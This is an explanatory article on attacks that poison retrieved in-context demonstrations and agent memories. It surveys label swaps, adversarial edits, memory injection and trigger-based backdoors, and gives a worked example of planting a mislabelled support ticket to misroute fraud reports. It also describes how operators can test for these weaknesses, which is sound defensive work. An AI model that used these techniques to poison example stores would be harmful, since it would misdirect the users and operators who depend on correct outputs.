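# Attacks on retrieved in-context examples: how they work, how to test for them and how to defend against them

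## How example retrieval works and where an attacker can interfere

A large language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Each worked example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its label, its answer, or the sequence of actions that dealt with it. Early systems showed the model the same few demonstrations for every request. Many systems now keep a larger collection, called an example store, and retrieve the few entries most similar to the user's request. This approach is called retrieval-based in-context learning. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 22 papers on it in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*.

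Retrieval tends to make the model more accurate. *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLaMA-2-7B averaged 79.9% accuracy on six text-classification datasets with randomly chosen demonstrations, and 83.2% with demonstrations from the best of three retrievers. But retrieval also makes the model's answers depend on a database, and more people can usually write to a database than to a model. Someone who alters or adds a stored example can change what the system does without changing the model's weights.

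### The prompt

Yu and colleagues write the prompt for a classification task like this:

P = I ⊕ π(x₁, y₁) ⊕ π(x₂, y₂) ⊕ … ⊕ π(xₖ, yₖ) ⊕ π(x_test, ∗)

Here I is the instruction, for instance to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a demonstration, an input with its label, and k is the number of demonstrations. The user's new input is x_test, and the asterisk marks the empty place where its label should go. The function π is a template that turns a pair into text, and ⊕ means joining texts end to end. The system then picks the label to which the model gives the highest probability:

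y_test = argmax over y of p(y | P; θ)

The weights θ stay fixed, so an attacker who can reach only the example store can influence the model only through the k pairs in the middle of the prompt. But the model receives the instruction, those pairs and the user's input as one continuous text, and nothing in the formula makes a doubtful pair count less than a sound one.

An example's position in the prompt also matters. Luo and colleagues cite work showing that models are more likely to predict answers that appear near the end of the prompt. If a system places the closest match last, right before the user's input, a bad example that closely matches the input would appear where it is most likely to influence the answer.

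### Choosing the examples

The retriever scores every stored example against the request and returns the k highest. One common way to score is by shared words. The standard formula is BM25, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, set out for exactly this use:

score(x) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, x) · (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, x) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |x| / avgdl) ]

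IDF(t) = log[ (N − nₜ + 0.5) / (nₜ + 0.5) ]

The sum runs over the words t of the request. f(t, x) is how often t occurs in the stored example x, |x| is the length of that example, avgdl is the average length in the store, and k₁ and b are constants. N is the number of stored examples, and nₜ is the number that contain t. A rare word counts for more than a common one, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long examples score slightly lower. If an attacker can guess the unusual words in a future request and writes a short example around them, that example will rank well.

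Embedding retrievers work on meaning instead. An encoder, itself a neural network, turns each text into a vector h, and the retriever compares the directions of two vectors by their cosine similarity:

sim(q, x) = (h_q · h_x) / (‖h_q‖ ‖h_x‖)

A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Two texts can score high without sharing any words. The choice of retrieval method may make little difference to accuracy. When Liu and colleagues gave models reasoning problems with demonstrations from a different subject area, the average scores for BM25 and embedding retrieval differed by 0.13 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

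Whichever method the operator picks, it normally compares the query only with the stored inputs, not with the answers. The embedding retriever SBERT works this way in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, as does at least one commercial product. Google Cloud's *Retrieve examples*, a documentation page for its Example Store service, describes a search that compares the user's query with each example's "search key" and returns three examples by default. The page's sample output includes an example that is wrong, presumably by mistake. The stored question is about the weather in Boston, but the recorded function call is for New York. The example still has a similarity score of 0.735 because the function call isn't part of the comparison. An attacker can therefore write an input that gets an example retrieved and attach any answer to it.

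A less common design, kNN-ICL (for "k nearest neighbours"), uses the store differently. The system runs every stored example through the model in advance, behind a fixed set of demonstrations, and saves the model's probability distribution over the next token along with the example's label. When a request arrives, the system runs it through the same prompt and finds the m saved distributions nearest to the new one. The measure of distance is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they part. The labels of those m neighbours then count towards the answer directly. Yu and colleagues mix them with the model's own prediction:

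score(y) = (1 − α) · p(y | P_test) + α · (share of the m neighbours with label y)

They set α to 0.2, so the neighbours supply a fifth of the score. (Their printed formula multiplies the neighbour count by a factor that the paper does not define; the natural reading is to divide by m, which gives a share.) The method comes from *kNN Prompting* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), but that version predicts the majority label among three neighbours and ignores the model's own choice of label. A neighbour with a wrong label in the store then adds a wrong vote, which the model's own choice cannot outweigh.

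### Agents that retrieve their past work

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in several steps, usually by calling tools or acting in some software environment. Many agents keep an experience memory: an example store that the agent fills with records of its own past tasks. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, write such an agent's prompt as

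(q₁, R₁), (q₂, R₂), …, (qₖ, Rₖ), q

where each qᵢ is a past request, each Rᵢ the reasoning steps that answered it, and q the new request. This is the classification prompt again, with a chain of steps where the label used to be.

The demonstrations are much longer, though. In the memory that *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes, a record holds the original instruction, the whole sequence of observations and actions, every tool call with its arguments and results, and the verdict of an automatic checker. The memory includes only the 623 runs that the checker accepted, but even these can contain detours and failed attempts from before the agent succeeded. A long record has more places where a bad step can go unnoticed than a one-word label does.

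Agents may also retrieve examples several times during a task. The agent in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian, 2025) looks up examples before it plans, again when it sees its surroundings, and again after each piece of reasoning. Storing its own successes raised its success rate on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, from 73% to 89%. But each lookup gives the agent another chance to retrieve a bad record, and a record that poorly matches the task as a whole may still closely match one step of it.

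### What a planted example needs

A poisoned example, one that an attacker has added or altered to change later outputs, does harm only if the store accepts it, the retriever returns it for the request the attacker has in mind, and the model then imitates it. In short, it must be stored, retrieved and followed. The chances multiply:

P(harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(followed, if retrieved)

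With invented figures of 90%, 50% and 60% for the three factors, the attack works 27% of the time. Many published experiments set one or two of these factors to 100%. For example, a researcher who writes the bad record into the store by hand has assumed the first condition, so the resulting success rate doesn't measure how hard that step would be for an outsider.

How hard it is to plant a bad example depends on the system. In Google's service, an uploaded example is available to the application immediately, without a code change or a new release, according to Google Cloud's *Example Store overview*. A company's review of its software releases will therefore not catch a bad example, unless someone adds a separate check. With experience memory, the agent writes the records itself. In the set-up that Dong and colleagues study, feedback from the user who made the request determines whether a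 record stays, and that user may be the attacker.

Retrieval and imitation are harder to separate than the formula suggests. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) measured, for a driving agent and others, how similar each request was to the records retrieved for it and how similar the agent's output was to the outputs in those records. When the memory grew with use, the two similarities rose together, which the paper calls the experience-following property. An attacker who makes a planted input resemble the victim's request may therefore make the record more likely to be both retrieved and imitated. However, the measurements cover records that the agent had produced itself, and the agent might be less likely to imitate a planted record with a strange answer.

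### A worked example: sorting support tickets

Suppose a company uses a language model to send support tickets to the right team, and its example store holds six old tickets. To keep the arithmetic simple, we represent each ticket as its set of content words instead of a learned embedding. The cosine similarity of two tickets is then the number of words they share divided by the square root of the product of their word counts. A customer writes, "Unknown charge on my card today," which has four content words: unknown, charge, card and today.

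| Stored ticket (content words) | Team | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
| unknown, charge, card, stolen | fraud | 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75 |
| charge, card, twice | billing | 2 / √(4 × 3) = 0.58 |
| card, used, unknown, shop | fraud | 2 / √(4 × 4) = 0.50 |
| charge, annual, plan | billing | 1 / √(4 × 3) = 0.29 |
| password, reset, fails, today | account | 1 / √(4 × 4) = 0.25 |
| app, crashes, login | technical | 0 / √(4 × 3) = 0 |

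With k = 3, the prompt contains the top three rows: two fraud tickets and one billing ticket.

An attacker who wants to delay reports of stolen cards from reaching the fraud team now adds a ticket to the store. Its content words are unknown, charge and card, and its label is billing. Its similarity to the request is 3 / √(4 × 3) = 0.87, which puts it first. The new top three are the planted ticket (billing, 0.87), the stolen card (fraud, 0.75) and the double charge (billing, 0.58). The planted ticket has displaced the one about the unknown shop, which was labelled fraud, so the majority has changed from two to one for fraud, the correct label, to two to one for billing.

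Whether the customer's ticket now goes to billing depends on the design. It goes to billing if the three labels simply vote, as in the method of Xu and colleagues. Under the mixed formula with α = 0.2, and assuming the same three tickets are the neighbours, the planted ticket moves about 0.07 of the score from fraud to billing. That changes the result only if the model was close to undecided, with between 46% and 54% of its own probability on fraud and the rest on billing. In ordinary retrieval-based in-context learning, the model sees the three demonstrations and may well still answer "fraud", so the only way to find out is to run it.

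The same planted ticket is harmless to other customers. When someone writes that their card was charged twice this month, the planted ticket ranks second, with a similarity of 0.58, and its label happens to be correct. A test on a general sample of tickets could easily show no loss of accuracy, so good benign accuracy (accuracy on requests not under attack) is weak evidence that a store is clean.

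The result also depends on the retriever, and an attack that fails against one may work against another. When the BM25 formula above scores the same seven tickets, the planted one misses the top three. The words "charge" and "card" now occur in four of the seven tickets, and the formula gives a negative weight to any word found in more than half the store. This happens because the collection is tiny. Among thousands of tickets, both words would be rarer and would raise the planted ticket's score.

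### Attacks on the prompt, the request and the facts

Some attacks do not involve the example store. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) alters demonstrations that are already in the prompt, without access to the model's internals. Such an experiment doesn't test storage or retrieval, only how far the model follows a bad example once it is in the prompt. The result is useful, but it assumes an unusual attacker, since someone who can edit the assembled prompt could generally edit the instruction too and would have little need to alter the examples.

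Other attacks alter the user's input, x_test in the formula, with typos or near-synonyms that leave the meaning clear to a person. These attacks leave no bad records in the store to find. Yu and colleagues test them separately from changes to the demonstrations and contamination of the store, so anyone reading a robustness figure should check which of the three it refers to. An attack can also combine these categories. AgentPoison (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) plants records that the retriever is meant to return only when the request contains a trigger, a word or phrase that switches on the attacker's chosen behaviour.

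A better-known attack poisons the passages used in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system looks up text, such as encyclopedia articles or company documents, so that the model can draw facts from it. The model repeats the false claim in a poisoned passage, whereas a poisoned demonstration shows it a way of answering, which it applies to a case that the demonstration never mentioned. The planted ticket above contains no false sentences, and somebody could really have written it. The harm comes from how its text and label are paired. Comparing stored text with trusted sources makes sense for passages, but it will therefore miss many bad demonstrations.

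Examples and passages are retrieved in much the same way, so some findings about passages are relevant here. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that every retriever it tested was substantially vulnerable to poisoning, especially those that score by dot product. The dot product is cosine similarity multiplied by the lengths of the two vectors, so an attacker can raise a poisoned entry's score by lengthening its vector as well as by turning it toward the query vector. An example store that ranks by dot product presumably has the same weakness, although the benchmark did not specifically test example retrieval.

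### What the attacker knows and controls

Published attacks start from very different assumptions about the attacker, and their success rates mean little apart from those assumptions. Four things vary most.

| | A weak attacker | A strong attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Write access | sends ordinary requests that the system may save | inserts or edits records directly |
| The retriever | knows only that similar records come back | has the encoder and can compute scores in advance |
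| The model | sees its answers | can read its probabilities or its weights |
| Other users' requests | has to guess them | can place a trigger in them |

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who fits mostly in the right-hand column. This attacker can insert a small number of records, has the encoder, and can count on the trigger appearing in the request. Such access is plausible when a store draws on public pages or an outside company hosts it. MINJA, the attack by Dong and colleagues, fits in the left-hand column. Its attacker is an ordinary user who sends requests and reads the replies but cannot change anyone else's input.

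MINJA requires a memory that several users share, which operators can check for in their own configuration. AWS's *Episodic memory strategy* explains that developers using Amazon's agent service choose the namespace that stores an agent's records of past episodes. One option pools all users' episodes, while others keep a separate space for each user or session. Separate spaces confine an attacker's records to the attacker's own account, unless the attacker takes over somebody else's. But the service also draws general lessons, called "reflections", from many episodes, and developers can store these in a broader namespace than the episodes. A lesson drawn from an attacker's episodes can then reach every user, even if no user's agent retrieves another user's episodes.

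## Testing how much altered examples lower accuracy

Researchers test whether a model follows bad examples by using a task with known answers. They alter the examples in the prompt and count how many more answers the model gets wrong. Yu and colleagues ran this test on retrieved examples, using seven attacks.

Yu and colleagues ran their experiments on six text-classification datasets. SST-2 and MR contain film reviews and CR contains customer reviews, all labelled positive or negative. In RTE and MNLI, the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another. In TREC, it is to sort questions into six types, such as questions about a person or a place. The main model was LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, with eight demonstrations per prompt. They compared random demonstrations with those picked by each of three retrievers: BM25 and two embedding retrievers, SBERT and Instructor.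 They also tested kNN-ICL, which predicts a label by a vote among the nearest stored examples.

Three of the attacks alter the user's input. TextBugger adds typos, TextFooler swaps in near-synonyms, and BERT-Attack substitutes words that fit the context. Another three alter the demonstrations, and one contaminates the store.

Yu and colleagues define the attack success rate as the relative loss of accuracy:

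attack success rate = (benign accuracy − accuracy under attack) / benign accuracy

On SST-2 with random demonstrations, an attack called advICL reduced the model's accuracy from 92.66% to 61.49%. The success rate is (92.66 − 61.49) / 92.66 = 33.6%, meaning the model lost about a third of its correct answers. Similar success rates can correspond to very different drops in accuracy. On MNLI, where the model scored only 53.63% before the attack, a success rate of 32.5% amounts to 17 percentage points, compared with 31 on SST-2. If an attack reduced accuracy on a two-label task from 92.66% to the 50% expected from random guessing, its success rate would be 46%. With the same starting accuracy, a rate well above 46% means the model does worse than chance.

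### Small changes of wording

advICL comes from *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*. It leaves the labels alone and edits the text of the demonstrations. A program first deletes each word in turn to see how much the model's probability for the correct answer changes, and ranks the words by that effect. It then works down the list. For each word it tries inserting a character, deleting one, swapping two, or replacing the whole word, and keeps whichever edit lowers the correct answer's probability most. Each edited demonstration must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original. The search stops when the model's answer changes. The attacker therefore needs the model's probabilities and the exact request, though not the weights.

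In the original experiments, with eight random demonstrations, advICL overturned 56% of LLaMA-7B's correct answers on SST-2, 91% on TREC, 98% on DBpedia (a set of encyclopedia entries to sort by topic) and 100% on RTE. With one demonstration, the figures were 42%, 42%, 59% and 78%. More demonstrations give the attacker more words to edit. Without the attack, the model was right 61.8% of the time on RTE, which has two possible answers. Many of its correct answers there were probably close calls, which makes the 100% figure less impressive.

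Yu and colleagues got a success rate of 14% on RTE with random demonstrations. They limited the edits to 15% of the text and, on RTE and MNLI, let the program edit only the shorter of the two statements. A success rate for this kind of attack means little unless such limits are reported with it. Yu and colleagues also used a newer model and a different prompt template, so the limits may not explain the whole difference from the original result. The template alone can have a large effect, as when the original researchers changed theirs for SST-2 and the success rate rose from 56% to 87%.

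These figures are also hard to apply to an example store, because a stored example serves many requests and an edit tuned to one may do nothing to the next. *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* tested this by reusing demonstrations edited for one input with other inputs. Accuracy fell by 33% in relative terms on DBpedia, 24% on SST-2 and 9% on TREC, and rose slightly on RTE. When the edits were tuned against 15 inputs at once, the relative losses were 72% on DBpedia, 41% on SST-2, 50% on TREC and 10% on RTE. Those figures are more realistic for a poisoned store, but the test still kept the same eight demonstrations together for every request, which a retriever would rarely do.

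### Swapped labels

Yu and colleagues designed the label-swapping attacks themselves. These attacks change only the labels of the demonstrations and leave the text intact. The program first replaces each label in turn with a meaningless word to see which labels influence the answer most. Starting with the most influential, it tries a wrong label, keeps the change if the correct answer becomes less probable, and moves on to the next until the model answers wrongly or the program reaches its limit on changes. This search is greedy, meaning that it takes the best step available at each point instead of looking for the best combination of changes.

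In the free version, the attacker can change any label to any other. On SST-2 with BM25 retrieval, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 0.1%. In the fixed version, the attacker must keep the count of each label unchanged, so if one positive example becomes negative, a negative one must become positive. This lowered accuracy to 34.2%, which is still well below random guessing.

Adding demonstrations doesn't weaken the attack, because the attacker can relabel all of them. Under fixed swaps on SST-2, the BM25 system's accuracy was 55.3% with two demonstrations and 15.1% with sixteen.

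These are worst cases because the program is given the request and its correct answer, and it chooses a new set of labels for every request. A real store holds one label per example, and a label that causes an error on one request may be harmless or even helpful on another.

### Irrelevant text in the store

For the remaining attack, Yu and colleagues replaced half of the stored demonstrations with sentences of similar length from news articles. Its success rate was only 4.0% with random demonstrations and 4.8% to 6.4% with retrieved ones.

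The idea comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which replaced every demonstration's input with unrelated text and lost 3 to 16 points of accuracy with most of the set-ups it tried. A store that is only half unrelated text is a milder test, and a retriever looking for neighbours of a film review should also pass over most of the news. The low figures suggest that an attacker gains little by adding random text to a store, but they don't measure the effect of entries written to resemble future requests.

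### Does retrieval help or hurt?

The table gives averages over the six datasets. Every row after the first shows attack success rates, measured as the relative loss of accuracy, so lower is better for the operator.

| | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor | kNN-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign accuracy (%) | 79.9 | 81.4 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 80.0 |
| TextBugger (%) | 53.6 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 50.1 | 52.7 |
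| TextFooler (%) | 55.7 | 52.0 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| BERT-Attack (%) | 67.7 | 62.9 | 63.5 | 59.8 | 63.9 |
| advICL (%) | 24.1 | 27.7 | 31.5 | 31.3 | 77.2 |
| Free label swaps (%) | 88.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 88.9 | 65.2 |
| Fixed label swaps (%) | 59.8 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 56.4 | 61.4 |
| Irrelevant text (%) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 6.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude in their abstract that retrieval lowers the success rate of attacks on the user's input by 4.87 points but raises the success rate of attacks on demonstrations by 2 points.

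The claim about inputs holds up reasonably well. The 4.87 points compare Instructor, the best retriever on this measure, with random demonstrations. BM25 gains 4.1 points and SBERT 4.0. Leaving out TREC reduces the gains to between 2.0 and 4.8 points, but all three retrievers still come out ahead. (DARD, the defence that the paper proposes, targets these altered inputs.)

The claim about demonstrations has much weaker support. Averaged over advICL and both kinds of label swap, the attack success rate is 57.6% for random demonstrations and 57.1%, 59.1% and 58.8% for the three retrievers. The retrievers' rates differ from the random rate by −0.5 to +1.5 points, which doesn't match the 2 points in the abstract. The average also hides results that go in opposite directions.

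Retrieval does seem to hurt under advICL. All three retrievers fare worse than random selection on every one of the six datasets except SST-2. The BM25 average in the table should probably be 26.7%, because the accuracies in the paper's appendix give 15.6% for SST-2, while the main table has 25.6%. The measure is relative, so the remaining accuracy also matters. Under advICL, the appendix figures average 60.7% for random demonstrations, 60.2% for BM25, 57.2% for SBERT and 57.1% for Instructor. All three retrievers therefore trail random selection under attack, although they lead it by 1.5 to 3.3 points on benign requests.

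Fixed label swaps appear to show the reverse, succeeding 59.8% of the time against random demonstrations and 53.0% to 56.4% against retrieved ones, but this difference comes largely from TREC. On TREC, the attack succeeded 41% of the time against random demonstrations and only 3% to 10% against retrieved ones. Without TREC, the rates are 63.7% for random selection and 61.7%, 63.5% and 67.0% for the retrievers. A likely reason is that a question's nearest neighbours in TREC tend to be questions of the same type. If nearly all eight demonstrations have the same label, exchanging labels among them changes almost nothing. A film review's neighbours share its subject and vocabulary but not necessarily its verdict, so retrieval doesn't give the same protection against label swaps on the sentiment datasets.

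Chance could account for many of the smaller gaps. RTE has 277 test items, so an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of almost 6 points either way. Choosing demonstrations at random adds more variation. Under fixed swaps on CR, accuracy had a standard deviation of 16.5 points across three draws. We wouldn't choose for or against retrieval based on these results, but they do show that retrieval's better benign accuracy doesn't come with matching protection against altered demonstrations.

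### kNN-ICL, other models and human readers

kNN-ICL did far worse than the other designs under advICL, with an average success rate of 77.2% and a range from 51% on MNLI to 96% on RTE. Yu and colleagues suggest that small edits to the demonstrations shift the model's probability distribution, and with it the set of stored examples that count as nearest. The size of the effect is surprising, given that the neighbours supply only a fifth of the score. Some of the kNN-ICL entries also look unreliable. The appendix lists identical benign accuracies, with identical standard deviations, for CR and TREC at two, four and sixteen examples, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The weakness shows up on the other four datasets too, so an operator who uses this design should test it, but we wouldn't rely on the exact figure.

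Yu and colleagues repeated the attacks on LLaMA-2-13B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, using only RTE. Most of the attacks still worked. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, was more sensitive to advICL but was almost unaffected by irrelevant text.

They also tested attacks built against one model on other models. Most succeeded 15% to 40% of the time on models of similar size. advICL did not work on other models at all, which makes sense because it fits its typos to one model's probabilities. Label swaps did work on other models, though less well on instruction-tuned ones. An attacker who doesn't know which model a system uses would therefore do better to change labels than to add typos.

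Moving from LLaMA-2-13B to the 70B version lowered the attacks' success rate by about 6 percentage points on average. This is weak evidence that larger models are harder to attack, because attacking the largest models directly took too much computation, so the researchers reused attacks built on smaller ones. An attack tuned to the 70B model might succeed more often. Mixtral, which routes each token through a few specialised sub-networks, was no safer than the smaller Mistral model, and sometimes less safe.

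Yu and colleagues also gave 100 RTE prompts to students and asked them to judge the answers from the context alone. The students scored 81% under advICL, 63% under free swaps and 75% under fixed swaps, against a baseline of 88%. The paper describes that baseline as the accuracy of the Instructor system, so the students might have scored differently on clean prompts. The students weren't asked to spot the altered examples, so the study doesn't show whether a human reviewer would catch them.

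### What these attacks take for granted

advICL and the label swaps start from demonstrations that the retriever has already chosen, so they don't show that a planted example would ever reach the prompt.

Retrievers normally compare only inputs, so relabeling an existing entry doesn't change its ranking. An advICL edit changes the input itself, so the misspelled entry may drop out of the top eight. Under BM25 in particular, a misspelled word adds nothing to the entry's score if it doesn't match a word in the request.

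In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 20%, 40% or 60% of the examples in the store a wrong answer and let the retriever choose among them. They tested LLaMA-2-7B on six tasks in which the model writes an answer or code. Scores fell as the share of wrong answers rose. On SCIQ, a set of science questions, the model with similarity retrieval gave the exact answer 29.3% of the time when 60% of the stored answers were wrong and unrelated to the question. Plausible wrong answers lowered scores less than unrelated ones. Using eight demonstrations instead of two generally made results worse, and similarity retrieval lost its advantage over random selection.

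The errors in this experiment were placed at random. Few attackers could corrupt 60% of a store, but an attacker who controls only a few entries can aim them at particular requests.

### Do the labels matter at all?

The damage from label swaps seems to contradict a well-known earlier finding by Min and colleagues that giving demonstrations random labels hardly changes accuracy. They tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each with two ways of scoring answers, on 26 datasets. Random labels lowered accuracy by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model which labels exist, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer. If demonstrations did nothing else, an attacker would gain little by corrupting labels.

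*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) disputes this. Its experiments cover 17 classification datasets and fit a straight line to the results:

y = β₀ + β₁ · s

Here y is accuracy and s is the percentage of demonstrations with correct labels. The slope β₁ was about 0.31, so each percentage point of wrong labels lowers accuracy by 0.31 points on average, and going from all correct to all wrong lowers it by about 31 points. The slope varied between datasets, from slightly below zero to 0.815 on a hate-speech dataset. On that dataset, the accuracy gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels was as large as 80 points for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Where the slope was close to zero, the model could usually hardly do the task even with correct labels, so wrong labels could not lower its accuracy much.

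Part of the disagreement came from the choice of scoring method. One method that Min and colleagues used scores each label by how probable the input is given that label, and it was less sensitive to wrong labels than asking the model for the label directly.

The size of the model also affects how much accuracy it loses. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label in the demonstrations but left the correct answers to the test questions unchanged. On a two-label task, a model that ignores the demonstrations keeps its accuracy, while one that follows them falls below 50%. The accuracy of small models barely changed, but that of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Being better at learning from examples also makes a model more likely to learn from bad ones. Instruction tuning reduced the effect.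 Google's PaLM fell to as little as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell below the accuracy expected from guessing. Yu and colleagues also found that swapped labels had a weaker effect on instruction-tuned models.

Later studies mostly support a middle position. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) finds that models use the labels, especially those nearest the end of the prompt, but never fully override what they learned about the labels in training. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise argues that small models cannot switch their predictions to match demonstrations with reversed labels.

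The choice of wrong labels also matters a lot. With two possible labels, random labelling leaves about half the demonstrations correct, so it is a much milder test than reversing the labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) points out that random labels test whether a model can keep giving the right answer despite noise, while reversed labels test whether it can pick up a new rule. The study found that both transformers and models with other designs could learn reversed labels from context.

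Accuracy seems to fall most when all the demonstrations share one wrong label. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models with up to 8 billion parameters, none of them instruction-tuned. Eight demonstrations with the same wrong label reduced accuracy to 12% or less in every model. Qwen3-8B fell from 86% with balanced labels to 0%, but it still scored 42% when seven of the eight labels were wrong. On a four-way task, random labels left accuracy between 45% and 73%, while repeating one wrong label in every demonstration reduced it to zero. The models seem to treat the labels in the prompt as the full list of permitted answers.

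This probably explains much of the gap between free and fixed swaps. A free search can change all eight labels to the same wrong answer, while a fixed search can do so only if the labels were all the same to begin with. This also matters for retrieval, since similar requests often share a label and the labels in a clean prompt may already be nearly unanimous. Position also mattered in Liu's test, where one correct demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when placed right before the request but had no effect at the start of the prompt.

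Liu's figures come from raw prompts. When an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters received the prompt in its normal chat format, the accuracy gap between balanced and unanimous labels shrank to 18 points. A typical chat model's accuracy therefore probably won't fall to zero, but an 18-point loss is still serious.

Some operators fine-tune a model on prompts that contain retrieved neighbours. This makes the model more likely to copy labels from its context, according to *Contrast Matters* (2026), which covers four open models and tasks such as translation and database queries. Test results from before such fine-tuning therefore no longer apply.

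Altered demonstrations can lower accuracy even when their answers are correct. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs of demonstrations and made sure every answer was still correct for its new input. Accuracy often fell, especially with smaller models, harder tasks and a larger share of altered demonstrations. Checking a store only for wrong answers would not detect these changes.

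### Evidence from newer models

The evidence for the large commercial models of 2025 and 2026 is indirect. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on problems with a wrong answer already in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. Performance fell by 38% on spatial mathematics and 40% on coding. Across the study's models, repeating a mistake five times instead of once lowered performance by a further 14% or more. These models clearly imitate errors in their context, but a user's suggestion carries a social pressure that a retrieved example may lack. The wrong answer was also to the same problem the model had to solve, whereas a retrieved example normally covers a similar one.

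Unaltered examples can also lower accuracy. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to decide whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard examples, it answered "yes" almost every time and got 53.9% of 154 cases right, compared with 92.9% without any examples. A team that measured accuracy only with those examples, and then found 54% after an attack, would conclude that the attack was harmless.

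None of these experiments combines a current frontier model with a retriever and altered labels. Larger models learn more readily from examples, but instruction tuning makes them more resistant to reversed labels, so the result for a given product is hard to predict from the older figures.

### Running the test on another system

An operator can run a version of this test in a day or so, given a few hundred past requests with known answers. Each request goes through the system several times:

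- with no demonstrations;
- with the retrieved demonstrations as they stand;
- with a wrong label on the closest match only;
- with wrong labels on half of the demonstrations;
- with the same wrong label on all of them.

The run without demonstrations guards against the problem with GPT-5.4. The run with one wrong label matters most for security because that attack is the easiest to carry out. If accuracy stays high in that run and collapses only when all the labels give the same wrong answer, the attacker has to fill most of the prompt. The demonstrations should be in the same order as in the real system, since a wrong label right before the request may affect the output more than one at the top.

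With 300 requests and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about 3.4 points either way, so the operator should compare the runs request by request instead of subtracting two averages. It also helps to count how many answers changed, because many can change without lowering the overall score. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) classified the sentiment of social media posts about health. Altered examples changed 67% of the predictions, yet the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.168 to 0.181. The classifier was already so poor that most changes presumably replaced one wrong answer with another.

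For some requests, the operator should also add a near-copy with a wrong label to the store, because corruption spread over the whole store can look harmless even when targeted corruption is harmful. The clearest evidence comes from *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which studies not language models but models that predict a missing value in a table from labelled rows in their context. One mislabelled near-copy of the row in question overturned most of the correct predictions, and three overturned almost all of them. The same copies with correct labels had almost no such effect. In earlier work that the paper cites, flipping the labels of the most central rows, without targeting a particular prediction, lowered accuracy by only a few points.

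## Testing whether altered examples can force a chosen answer

Many attackers want to cause one particular mistake, but a fall in accuracy shows only that altered examples cause mistakes of some kind. A spammer, for example, needs the filter to answer "not spam". To test whether an attacker can force a chosen answer, testers pick a target answer in advance and count how often the system gives it. The attack success rate is usually the share of requests with a different correct answer that still get the target answer, though some of the studies below count something else.

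Several of these attacks are backdoors, meaning the system behaves normally until a trigger appears in the request. Earlier backdoors required poisoned training data or altered weights, but these work through the demonstrations alone.

### Correct labels with a trigger

ICLAttack comes from *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024). The attacker picks a target label, say "negative" for film reviews, and adds the same irrelevant sentence to some negative demonstrations but none of the positive ones. When a later review ends with that sentence, the model tends to answer "negative", even if the review is favourable. *ICLShield* (2025) explains such attacks as a competition between the real task and the attacker's rule, both of which the model infers from the demonstrations.

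*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls a poisoned example "clean label" if a human labeller would agree with its label. In the support-ticket store, an attacker could add the same polite closing line to several genuine billing tickets and leave their correct labels in place. A later report of a stolen card that ends with that line might then go to billing, and an audit of the stored labels would find nothing wrong.

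The trigger has to appear in the request. Attackers can put it there themselves when they write the text that the system judges, such as spam, job applications or product reviews. To affect other people's requests, they need some way to insert text into those requests.

Zhao and colleagues assumed an attacker who builds the whole prompt, such as the operator of a third-party spam filter. They used 10 to 12 demonstrations, four to six of which carried the trigger, and tested open models with 1.3 to 180 billion parameters, all released by 2023. On the film reviews in SST-2, the attack succeeded 94.3% of the time on average across five of Meta's OPT models. Accuracy on ordinary requests averaged 91.7%, compared with 91.3% without the attack. Across all the models and tasks, this accuracy fell by at most 7.8 percentage points, so it gives little warning of an attack.

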